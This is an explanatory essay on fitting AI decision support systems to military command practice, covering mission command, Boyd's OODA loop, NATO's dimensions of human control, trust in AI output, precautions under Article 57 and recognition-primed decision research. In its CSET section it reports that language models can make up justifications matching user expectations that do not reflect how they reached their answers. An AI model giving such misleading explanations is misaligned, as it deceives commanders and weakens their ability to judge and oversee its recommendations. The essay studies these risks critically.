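# Designing military AI around how commanders decide under enemy action

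## Military command and the AI systems that support it

In military command, an officer called the commander exercises legal authority over an armed force and is responsible for what it does. A staff of officers usually gathers information, prepares options and writes the orders. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the software that helps with this work, known as decision support systems, back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as large decision trees. Current systems use artificial intelligence and learn patterns from data instead. They collect reports and sensor readings, describe the situation, and offer assessments or options to the people who decide. These systems have spread quickly, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (a top-level headquarters for a region or a function) held licences for one of them, the Maven Smart System.

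### Commanders, staffs and levels of command

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic manual on the subject, defines command and control as the authority and direction that a duly appointed commander exercises over the forces placed under him or her. NATO's definition is almost the same. Commanders may delegate authority to deputies, subordinate commanders and staff officers, but they cannot delegate responsibility for what their subordinates do. Under that rule, an officer who approves a plan proposed by software is as responsible for it as if a staff captain had proposed it.

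Most of what a commander knows comes through the staff. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, Van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues describe the "battle rhythm", a fixed series of meetings and briefings in which the staff presents its analysis and the commander approves products, gives guidance or decides. The staff chooses beforehand what to include in each briefing. AI now makes some of those choices, so it can influence a decision long before anyone asks it for a recommendation.

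Armed forces distinguish three levels of command. At the tactical level, units fight battles and engagements, often within minutes or hours. The operational level links those battles into a campaign across a theatre. The strategic level concerns the aims of the war and the national resources behind them. Commanders want different help at different levels. A tactical air defender needs to know which aircraft pose a threat and which units can intercept them, while the head of a combatant command may want to know that an adversary's forces have begun to behave oddly. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, matches a layer of data to each level. The tactical layer contains live feeds from sensors and weapons, the operational layer contains combined intelligence and supply information, and the strategic layer contains slowly changing material such as maps, policy and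 logistics networks.

### Commander's intent and mission command

Plans seldom survive contact with an enemy. Armies rely mainly on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end result, to keep a force acting together once the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army wants this statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels of command down to remember without the written order.

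Commanders write the intention paragraph of an operation order themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name, but that he wrote only the intention, because everything else in the order had to serve it. This division of labour suggests that software can take over much of the drafting Slim's staff did, but not the writing of the intention.

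Mission command depends on this statement. The commander gives subordinates the purpose, the resources and the limits, and leaves them to work out the method. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, who thought the advantage a commander expects from constant personal intervention is "largely illusory". The U.S. Army's practical reason for it is that no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important choice in a battle.

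The manual takes as its model Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of 4 April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, push as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. He declined to lay down a plan of campaign and asked to see Sherman's. Sherman sent his plan six days later. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or a third Union army, a task he had inferred from their common purpose.

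Under mission command, how tightly a commander should control subordinates depends on the operation. The landing phase of an air assault needs exact timing between units, whereas a pursuit benefits from local initiative. Mission command also requires competent subordinates, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. Decision support systems could help build that understanding by giving every headquarters the same information. However, they could also tempt a general with a live view of every company to start directing every company, a habit Moltke warned against.

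### The OODA loop and the weight Boyd put on orientation

The best-known description of how commanders decide is the OODA loop, developed by John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel. In his account, people in conflict repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act. For example, a drone crew observes enemy vehicles leaving a village. The staff then orients by working out whether the enemy is retreating, regrouping or baiting a trap. The commander decides to send a company forward, and the company acts by moving, which changes what the drone crew sees next.

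Many writers take Boyd's OODA loop to mean that whoever completes it faster wins. Van Rijn and colleagues largely present it this way, saying that a force gains the advantage by "getting inside" the opponent's cycle. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, called the claim that the shorter loop always wins an over-simplification of Boyd's work. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft of the loop into a computer graphic, argued in *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020) that a plain circle of four steps loses much of the idea's value.

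Boyd's own diagram, in his collected briefings, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, is more complicated than a circle. Orientation is in the middle and includes cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and taking ideas apart and recombining them. Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and to action. These arrows mean that people's beliefs steer where they look, and that people often act on those beliefs without making a separate decision.

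In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing last printed in 1987, Boyd called orientation the most important part of the observe-orient-decide-act loop because it shapes the other three steps. He began with American failures, among them the evacuation of Saigon and the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, and complained that the institutional response was always more sensors, computers and displays. He wanted leaders and subordinates to share varied experiences until they saw situations in similar ways and needed fewer explicit messages. He also warned that a command system that turns its users' attention towards itself will disintegrate.

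One of his cases shows how good orientation can work. In the June 1967 war, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish received the usual reports from below. He also visited units by helicopter, had some of his staff follow two divisions and report directly to him, and listened to his subordinates' radio networks. Listening in once allowed him to correct an "entirely false" picture of the battle that was forming at a subordinate headquarters. More of the usual reports might not have helped him, whereas the radio gave him information that did not pass through the people who were mistaken.

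*Speed versus Quickness*, a 2015 note by Boyd's associate Chuck Spinney, explains how a faster side can lose. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies spent months persuading the German high command that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. They invented an army under General Patton, with its own radio traffic, and read coded German messages to check whether the deception was working and adjust it. German units reacted faster than Allied ones at the tactical level, but Hitler and his high command held back armoured reserves for a landing at the Pas-de-Calais that never came. Six months later, the German offensive in the Ardennes took the Allies by surprise, because they had come to depend on intercepted messages and the Germans had organised the attack over secure land lines.

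These selected examples cannot establish how often a better picture beats a faster reaction, and Spinney himself calls his general version over-simplified. Boyd did not dismiss speed, because he thought that a force with harmony and initiative but no variety or rapidity becomes rigid and predictable. The U.S. Army still wants its forces to make and carry out effective decisions faster than the enemy. A narrower, more defensible conclusion is that saved time is useful when the picture is roughly right. When the picture is wrong, faster processing may simply hasten a bad decision, as the Government of Canada notes in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023). Pfaff adds that adaptability depends on people breaking up and rebuilding their mental models, since even a good model gradually stops matching reality. AI can speed up that work by connecting observations to their context, but it can also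 distort it if the data are biased or the staff treats a probability as a certainty.

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A staff may perceive every enemy bridging vehicle and plot it on a map, but fail to comprehend that together the vehicles mean a river crossing. Or it may comprehend this but misjudge the hour of the crossing, which is a failure of projection. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), researchers have used the three levels to work out what information particular roles need in military aviation and in command and control. The levels are also useful for checking any display, because a map that shows every vehicle may greatly help a staff with perception without helping it with comprehension or projection.

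### Six functions of a decision support system

There is no agreed definition of an AI decision support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) give the most practical one in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They list six functions and expect a system to perform all of them. One example is their proposal for supplying artillery units with ammunition. Units now report their stocks and their expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, and planners put the orders together by hand. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

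| Function | What the software does | Example from ammunition supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps a current store of knowledge | Combines stock reports, planned fire missions and the state of the roads |
| Generate | Produces information for a particular user's role | Warns a supply planner which batteries will probably run short, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A planner sets up a map of only those batteries with less than a day's shells |
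| Automate | Carries out steps that put a decision into effect | Keeps a draft ammunition order up to date for the commander to review and send |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge | Sends an allied headquarters the supply picture without the details it may not see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Reads the status of guns from the Army's artillery control system, so that nobody retypes it |

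The consequences of a mistake differ by row. A planner can still catch a wrong warning under "generate", whereas an error in an automated order may reach the trucks. The systems in the first row are also harder to build than they look. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle is access to data rather than programming, because much of what such a system needs is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

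Wood and colleagues set a threshold lower than six and also count narrower tools as decision support, such as the face recognition system that the company Clearview AI offered to Ukraine. That system does one job, and its overall reliability remains unclear.

### Four kinds of AI, and why claims about them do not transfer

The six functions describe what a system does for its users. They do not specify which techniques it uses, and several very different techniques are called AI.

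A classifier attaches labels to sensor data. It takes an image and returns a label such as "tank", usually with a confidence score. It typically fails when the conditions of use differ from those in its training data. For example, developers train it on European winter scenes and a unit then uses it in a desert, or they train it on sharp images and only blurred ones are available in combat. The score offers limited protection, since a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. Still, as Pfaff points out, an operator can look for the tank in the sensor data. He calls this check straightforward in concept but difficult in practice, and it gets harder as the number of images grows.

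People give an optimiser a goal, a list of available resources and a set of rules, and it searches for the allocation that best meets the goal within those rules. Planning a day of air attacks is a problem of this type. Each target needs suitable weapons, the weapons need aircraft, and the aircraft need crews, escorts and tankers, so one late change can upset the whole schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the task to the scheduling that parcel companies do every day, and expect software to produce a plan in minutes for people to review. Planners can check that no aircraft is due in two places at once, but the optimiser's output won't show them whether they ranked the targets sensibly. The parcel comparison is also limited because an enemy can move targets to disrupt the schedule, and parcel companies don't face an opponent who does this.

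Language models can summarise reports, answer questions, draft orders and propose courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out a mission. They also hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact. Given time, an officer can check a summary against its source documents, but a proposed course of action can't be checked this way because nobody can know in advance whether it will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound. Pfaff observes that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, which more data can solve, and mysteries, such as the enemy's intention, which more data may not solve.

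Van Rijn and colleagues expect language models to suggest creative courses of action, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit them to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of a document that partner nations may read. The cautious position is stronger where nobody can check the output before acting on it. Even preparing those documents is risky, though, because one missed detail reveals a secret.

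Agents carry out several steps towards a goal, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Asked to assess an air strike, an agent might collect the pilots' reports, search for later images of the target, compare the two and draft a damage assessment. Mistakes in early steps can carry over into later ones. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, and nobody corrects the errors, the agent will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. An agent that checks its own work may do better, but testing steps individually will not show by how much.

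Wood and colleagues conclude from differences like these that criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. The tendency of language models to invent facts, for example, is no reason to reject a scheduling program. Praise does not always carry over either, so a high score for recognising vehicles is no evidence that a language model can plan a flank attack. Some concerns apply to all of these systems, such as bad input data and people trusting machines too readily.

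Commanders will often use several AI techniques through a single interface. Palantir's MetaConstellation platform, for example, combines models that detect objects in images, models that process text, alerts that follow rules set by the user, and an interface that takes questions in plain English. If a commander asks it where the enemy's armour is, a language model may give a clear answer based on a doubtful label from a classifier. Unless the designers include the classifier's uncertainty in the answer, it will read the same whether or not the label is doubtful.

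## What a commander needs before relying on an AI system

A commander can have full legal authority to refuse an order that software drafted, yet sign it without a real chance to judge it. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations call this "nominal human control", according to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Under nominal control, a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame afterwards, and has too little time, understanding or influence to change the result.

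Suppose a division with one brigade in reserve guards two river crossings, North and South. At 06:00 the commander orders the South bridge kept intact, because the division will counterattack across it at 18:00. At 10:00 sensors report 60 vehicles near North. The division's decision support system then recommends sending the reserve to North and demolishing the South bridge so that the enemy cannot cross there while the reserve is away.

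### NATO's six dimensions of human control

A NATO team described six dimensions of human control of AI, and a later NATO research group based four years of work on them. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a commander can lose any of them while keeping the right to approve.

Freedom of choice is how far the user can choose from all the available courses of action. The division's system might offer three plans that all send the reserve to North immediately and differ only in the route. When the commander picks one, the log records a human choice, even though the system left out the option of waiting half an hour for a drone to look at the vehicles. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think-tank memo, attributes the thin policy scrutiny of such systems to a mistaken belief that they leave human judgment intact.

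The user also needs to be able to affect the system's behaviour, either while it runs or by setting limits beforehand. The user has little control if the screen offers only "accept" and "reject". Automation elsewhere in the headquarters can also remove that control. If software has already sent fuel trucks and drones north based on the draft plan, changing the plan may be more disruptive than accepting it.

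A commander needs time for more than the decision itself. In the NATO group's sample wording, a system must leave a trained person enough time to understand the situation, understand the state of the system, predict its behaviour, decide, and act on the decision. In a March 2026 statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true, but a commander who gets a plan in seconds and must answer within a minute has time to do little more than read it. The saved time helps only if the headquarters gives some of it to the person who decides.

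A commander or deputy can misunderstand what is happening on either side of the river. The 60 vehicles may be an assault force, a supply column, decoys or partly civilian traffic, and no one can tell which from the number alone. Understanding one's own side matters just as much. A deputy who is on duty at 10:00 and has not heard why the South bridge is important may think the recommendation to demolish it is sensible.

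Understanding the system means knowing where its information comes from, how good that information is and what its recommendations are based on. A report of sixty vehicles may combine counts from several sensors, or it may come from one radar that counted the same column twice. The commander may also assume that a recommendation reflects the 06:00 order when nobody entered that order.

Finally, a commander needs to be able to predict how the system will behave and how its surroundings will affect it. Suppose the approved plan lets the software reroute the brigade whenever a road closes. By noon the brigade could be on a road the commander never considered, even though the approval is still formally valid.

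These dimensions are a basis for design, and the paper does not measure how often each one fails. Its sample requirements leave amounts in square brackets, such as "[sufficient time]", for each project to fill in and then test with users in live or simulated conditions. Choosing those amounts is probably the hardest part. According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, the group's final report treats control as part of a complex system of people and technology, not a simple attribute. An army therefore cannot secure human control just by buying software, because control also depends on the staff's habits and the commander's workload.

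Three needs follow from the failures of understanding and prediction. The commander and the system both need awareness of earlier decisions, because a recommendation made without regard to the 06:00 order can otherwise look sound. They also need awareness of enemy action, including the possibility that the enemy arranged the 60 vehicles for the sensors to find. And they need to anticipate outcomes, since moving the reserve to North changes what the enemy can do at South. Freedom of choice, the ability to intervene and time depend more on when and how a headquarters uses the software.

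### Pfaff's argument about trust

A commander who controls an AI system still needs a reason to believe its output, and the usual reason is the system's record. Philosophers call this standard computational reliabilism. Pfaff lists four signs that count in a system's favour: engineers have verified and validated the model, it holds up in varied conditions, it has a known history of successes and failures, and experts have found its assumptions adequate. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a short companion to his monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that such signs support trust in some outputs far better than in others.

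His first premise is that a record of accuracy justifies trust when people can check whether the outputs were right. An analyst can check a classifier by comparing its labels with the images, and engineers can use any errors to retrain the model. After many checks, the army knows roughly how often the classifier errs, at least in similar conditions.

The second premise is that the commander cannot check a plan, or a reading of enemy intent, in this way when he needs to. Nobody can confirm at 10:00 that the enemy means to cross at North, or that the reserve would stop him. Pfaff adds that the answer may stay disputed afterwards. If a staff reports that a supply depot is likely to be in a certain wood, and troops find no depot there, the report may still have been correct, because it claimed only that the evidence made a depot likely.

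Pfaff's next premise is that more data will not always close the gap. It relies on the distinction between puzzles and mysteries in John Kay and Mervyn King's book *Radical Uncertainty*. The number and type of vehicles at North is a puzzle, but whether they are there to cross or to draw the reserve away from South is a mystery, and the enemy commander may not have decided yet. New information can even increase uncertainty, an effect called dilation. For example, a report from an agent who may be working for the enemy could be evidence for or against a crossing, so a careful staff might end up with a wider range of reasonable probabilities than before.

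A system can also be right for bad reasons. Pfaff recalls a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves very reliably, until researchers found that it was responding to snow in the background. It was accurate on the pictures it was tested on, but would have failed on pictures with different weather. Similarly, a planning model could excel in exercises because it had learned the habits of the officers who played the enemy.

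If the record gives officers no grounds to trust a plan, they tend to fall back on experience and accept plans that resemble their own. Pfaff thinks this is unsafe too, because it strengthens the biases they already have. His example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in which Grant left his supply lines behind, crossed the Mississippi and manoeuvred between two enemy forces. The move broke accepted principles, and Sherman did not see its potential, but Vicksburg fell. Pfaff concedes that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure. The case therefore shows that experience can lead officers to reject a plan that works, but it gives no reason to trust unusual plans in general.

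Pfaff concludes that past accuracy cannot by itself justify relying on an AI system's plan or its reading of intent. A good record may add to the danger, because people check a reliable machine less. He wants commanders to ask whether the people, software and data together suit the operation, and he proposes measures of their fitness for purpose.

### Can a record of forecasts justify trust?

People have good reason to trust weather forecasters, even though nobody can check tomorrow's forecast today. Over many days, anyone can count how often it rained when forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. An army could score a decision support system's forecasts in the same way.

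This objection is partly right, because a single outcome cannot refute a claim about likelihood. But if a system calls an attack "likely" a hundred times and only ten attacks follow, the staff has good reason to doubt its warnings. Pfaff himself accepts that people can know probabilities, and points out that American intelligence agencies have a standard for expressing them.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) explains several limits of the comparison with weather. Weather follows physical laws that scientists understand reasonably well, and instruments constantly record it in the same environment that forecasters want to predict. Even so, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Combat data are scarcer, and armies hide their rarest and most valuable capabilities. Research has found that few tactical or operational combat models, apart from those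 based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

The same study uses a coin to explain what a long record can and cannot show. Enough tosses will show that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but they won't help anyone predict the next toss. Likewise, the commander could learn from a scored record how much weight to give a warning about North, but not whether these 60 vehicles will cross. The record is still useful, because commanders rarely expect certainty.

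War also makes the system harder to score. An opponent who notices that his movements have become predictable can change them, so a pattern that used to hold may fail. The commander's response can also distort the score. If the reserve moves to North and the enemy calls off the crossing, the warning looks false, although acting on it may have prevented the attack. Plans are even harder to score, because a headquarters sees the result of only the plan it carried out.

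The objection therefore narrows Pfaff's conclusion without overturning it. A scored record can justify considerable trust in forecasts of frequent events whose outcomes are soon known, such as when a convoy will arrive or how many shells a battery will fire by evening. It offers much less support for the claim that today's main attack will come at North, and very little for the claim that one plan is better than the others. A staff can ask the software how soon the vehicles could reach the river, because such forecasts have a long record, and treat any answer about the vehicles' purpose as a hypothesis for the commander to judge.

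### CSET's questions about scope, data and people

CSET published the study by Probasco and colleagues as a guide for commanders who must judge what an AI system can and cannot do. The study's framework covers the system's scope, the data behind its conclusions, and how people and software work together.

A system's scope includes the conditions its developers built and tested it for. Other systems besides image classifiers fail outside those conditions. Models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The division should therefore ask whether anyone has tested its vehicle detector on a wooded riverbank. The framework also separates predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about what people will do, which deserve more scrutiny.

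Scope also depends on the user. A trained intelligence officer can work with a language model's summaries because their background helps them notice a missing indicator or an invented fact. Probasco and colleagues would not give the same tool to a senior commander who lacks that background, even though it is natural to want to give the busiest person the most convenient tool.

The questions about data apply to friendly forces as well as the enemy. Units with poor communications may not report their position or status accurately, while a single sensor can flood the system with data about one place. At the river, if a drone were working over the North crossing but not the South, the system would receive many reports from North and few from South. A map of those reports could make South look quiet just because no drone was watching it.

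The study warns that language models can make up justifications for their recommendations. These tend to match what the user expects and do not reflect how the model reached its answer. The research it cites found that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations, so asking a language model why it chose North gives the commander little assurance. Organisations add another risk when they assume that software that seems easy to use lets them cut staff or demand faster decisions.

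Probasco and colleagues cite the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, which defends ships at short range, as a precedent for handling these risks. It can fire autonomously, but the Navy enables that setting only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to authorise decision support similarly, for a particular time, place and context, and to withdraw it when conditions change. They also recommend training and qualifying operators, certifying units regularly, appointing an officer for responsible AI in each unit, and recording failures so that others can learn from them.

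The framework gives a commander questions to ask about an AI system but does not say which answers are good enough, and the commander will be unable to answer some of the questions. Probasco and colleagues lacked exact information about the inner workings of the products they surveyed, and they warn that military buyers may lack it too. A division commander cannot examine training data during a battle, so the organisation that tested and bought the system has to supply the answers beforehand, including a plain list of the conditions in which the system is known to fail.

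### The legal duty to verify targets and take precautions

The law of armed conflict sets a further requirement when the decision is to attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges the attacking side to take precautions for civilians. IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, divides the article into seven components. Attackers must:

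- take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects;
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
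- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, where several offer a similar military advantage.

The United States has signed the Protocol but never ratified it, although its own manual on the law of war also requires feasible precautions.

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include staff officers as well as the commander. It applies to the particular target, so before the division shells the 60 vehicles, its officers must do everything feasible to establish that the vehicles are military. The classifier's good record is relevant evidence, but the officers must still send a drone for a second look if they have one and the time to use it. Faster software could raise the standard in practice, since an hour saved on staff work may make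 another check feasible.

These duties continue after approval. If a later image shows buses among the vehicles, it has to reach somebody who can stop the guns. That duty is harder to fulfil if the system sends new images only to the intelligence section while the artillery has the fire order.

Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to do it, so machines might one day do it as well or better. Even on that reading, someone or something must do the analysis, so an officer who approves a strike without knowing whether it was done cannot rely on this argument.

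Most of the decisions in the scenario are not decisions to attack. The general duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, but the detailed rules on verification do not cover where to send the reserve. The commander is responsible for that decision because they are in command.

A commander can be criminally liable for violations by subordinates that he or she should have known about. Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that commanders cannot meet this standard when AI-enabled autonomous systems carry out tasks across a mission. They propose judging commanders by whether they acted reasonably, with training broad enough for fellow officers to make that judgement. They would hold the officials who approved a weapon liable, instead of the commander, if it causes a violation that was objectively foreseeable.

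Their argument concerns weapons, and "impossible" is too strong for decision support, where a person still decides whether to fire after the system makes a recommendation. However, the way they divide responsibility suits these systems well. The commander cannot discover at 10:00 that the vehicle detector confuses farm lorries with army trucks. The people who tested it could have found this out and warned the division. The commander is still responsible for acting on a bare count of 60 vehicles when there was time to find out what they were.

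## Fitting AI to the order and timing of decisions

A commander may spend a day choosing a plan and less than a minute changing it once fighting starts. Software that compares ten options can help during planning but may only get in the way during that minute. Designers therefore need to know when each decision comes and how long people have to make it.

### The seven steps of formal planning

The U.S. Army plans operations with the military decision-making process. Its seven steps can take days or weeks, according to *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022).

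| Step | What enters | What leaves | What the commander decides | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order from the higher headquarters | A planning timetable and an early warning to subordinate units | How much time to spend on planning | Relevant maps, reports and earlier orders |
| 2. Mission analysis | The order, intelligence and the state of the force | A mission statement, with facts and assumptions | The mission statement, the intent and guidance for the staff | A list of tasks and deadlines, and reports that contradict an assumption |
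| 3. Course of action development | The mission, intent and guidance | Several distinct courses of action | Which ones deserve further work | Draft options, with checks on time, space and resources |
| 4. Course of action analysis (war game) | Those options and the enemy's likely actions | Revised options and a list of expected decisions | What to change when a weakness appears | Travel times, fuel needs and possible enemy replies |
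| 5. Course of action comparison | War game results and criteria | A staff recommendation | How much each criterion counts | Scores, and how they change with the criteria |
| 6. Course of action approval | The recommendation | One approved course of action | Which plan to adopt and which risks to accept | The evidence and open questions behind the recommendation |
| 7. Orders production | The approved plan | An operation order | Whether the order expresses the intent | Draft text and checks for contradictions |

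Suppose the division at the two river crossings received its mission 24 hours before its defence had to be ready. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. The division's staff would have eight hours and its brigades sixteen. Software that finds every task and deadline in the higher headquarters' order could save the staff an hour of reading, which the division could give to the brigades.

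Much of the interest in AI, including US Air Force experiments on generating options, concerns the third step. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action. In 2022, Kase and colleagues saw few opportunities to bring AI guidance into the process. By 2026, language models were part of the Maven Smart System. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a former technology chief of the programme said the models could help analysts develop courses of action.

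In the war game, staff officers play out each option against the enemy's likely responses. At the river, they could find that the counterattack fails without the South bridge. Software can quickly calculate whether a tank battalion would get across in time, but not whether the enemy would leave the bridge standing.

Staffs often compare the surviving plans by scoring them. Suppose Plan A gets 9 points for speed and 4 for safety, while Plan B gets 5 and 7. If both criteria count equally, A wins by 13 to 12. If safety counts double, B wins by 19 to 17. Software can add up such scores for a hundred plans, but the commander still has to decide how much speed matters relative to safety. A system that shows which weights change the ranking helps the commander more than one that only puts A at the top.

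A badly chosen measure can also spoil the comparison. Gallitelli gives the example of the body count, which American forces used to judge progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy losses to please their superiors, and the figures were a poor guide to the enemy's will to keep fighting. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure of success.

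Units that run short of planning time often leave out steps, according to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook. A language model could speed up staff work enough for units to keep those steps. It could also hide the fact that steps were skipped, because it can produce a complete and well-written order for a plan that nobody has tested in a war game.

### Decisions once fighting has begun

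When sensors report the 60 vehicles at 10:00, the division does not have another eight hours to plan. The U.S. Army has a shorter method, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial study guide, lists it among five Army planning methods. Staff officers compare the situation with the existing order to determine whether a decision is needed. They then work out a response, check it and send it to the units. They usually develop only one response, because they want a workable one in time and the commander's intent already sets the direction.

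AI can help most in comparing the situation with the order. The Automated Planning Framework, a US Army tool that Kase and colleagues describe, tracks actual progress against the plan. An alert that the enemy is two hours ahead of the staff's assumptions would show the commander that the plan may need changing, which ten new plans would not.

Formal planning also prepares for decisions during the fighting. In the war game, the staff identifies decision points, which are times or events at which the commander expects to make a decision. For example, the commander may plan to decide about the reserve if enemy bridging vehicles pass a certain road junction. The staff marks these points on a map overlay called a decision support template. A table called a decision support matrix lists the conditions and the planned action for each.

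The commander also lists in advance the information each choice will need. The Army calls this list the commander's critical information requirements. Some items concern the enemy, such as whether bridging vehicles have passed the junction, and others concern the commander's own force, such as whether the reserve has enough fuel to reach North. The list has to be short because every item is a reason to interrupt the commander. Software is well suited to watching hundreds of data feeds for a few items like these.

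An alert must also come early enough to act on. Suppose an enemy column needs three hours to drive from the junction to North. The reserve needs two hours to get there, and the staff needs 20 minutes to write and send its orders. That leaves 40 minutes to detect the column, confirm the report and decide. An alert that comes when the column is an hour from the river is too late, even if it is accurate.

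Units often neglect these tools. The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020) draws on observations from the National Training Center, where US Army units fight mock battles against a resident opposing force. Task force command posts displayed or referred to a template, a matrix or decision points on their shared map in fewer than 10 per cent of battles. Fewer than 30 per cent of the leaders sampled marked the enemy on the maps and notes they fought from. The opposing force used decision points effectively. Software could keep decision points visible on a live map, but only if the staff has identified and entered them.

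### How experienced commanders decide

The formal process assumes that people choose well by comparing options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army, examined how experienced people make decisions under time pressure. The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual fires.

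The interviews covered 156 decision points, or moments when the officer could have acted differently. In 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that went with it. Officers compared options in 18 cases and had to devise a new one in 11. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute, and the officers rarely felt that they had chosen between alternatives.

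In Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model, an experienced commander recognises the type of situation from certain cues. This brings to mind a typical action and an expectation of what should happen next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action, and adjusts or rejects it if it would fail. The commander considers another action only after rejecting the first.

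One of their cases shows why the expectation matters. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the heart of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that this fire did not match the pattern he knew.

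The study relied on memory, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. It examined how officers decided but did not judge whether they decided well. One of its cases was a fire at an oil pumping station that lasted almost a week and was outside the local firefighters' experience. In that fire, 12 of the 22 decisions involved comparing or constructing options, so recognition seems to work less often when people face something new.

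Commanding the response to a large forest fire is closer to the work of a military headquarters, since the commanders direct thousands of people and depend on reports. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied 17 such commanders and 110 decision points. In 51 per cent of these, the commanders used recognition both to understand the situation and to choose the action. The share was 56 per cent for decisions within their own speciality and 39 per cent for organisational ones, such as negotiating for resources, although the difference could be due to chance. The typical decision took between five minutes and an hour. Earlier work by the same group had found that novices compared options more than experts did, and that commanders deliberated more often about the situation than about the options.

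Naval officers show a similar pattern. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports an analysis of captains and tactical action officers defending ships against aircraft. When these officers assessed a situation, 87 per cent of their information exchanges involved matching events to ones they knew, and 12 per cent involved building a story to explain something new. They chose 94 per cent of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement.

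### Helping a commander check a recognition

Quick recognition can be wrong. In simulations, Morrison and colleagues saw teams form an early view of an aircraft and keep it regardless of new information. Their project began after the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

They built displays around the way these officers already decided. One showed an aircraft's past movements, so officers didn't have to remember whether it had been climbing or descending. Another showed the planned responses and the time available for each. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, the missing information, and the assumptions behind it. For instance, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft carried a weapon to call it a threat, and could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

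Eight expert teams worked through two simulated scenarios with an early version of the system and two without it. With it, they identified more of the critical contacts early, took more defensive actions against imminent threats and needed fewer messages to clarify the situation. The test was small and could not separate the effects of the individual displays. The designers dropped one display, which used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft fitted the template of a known threat, because officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

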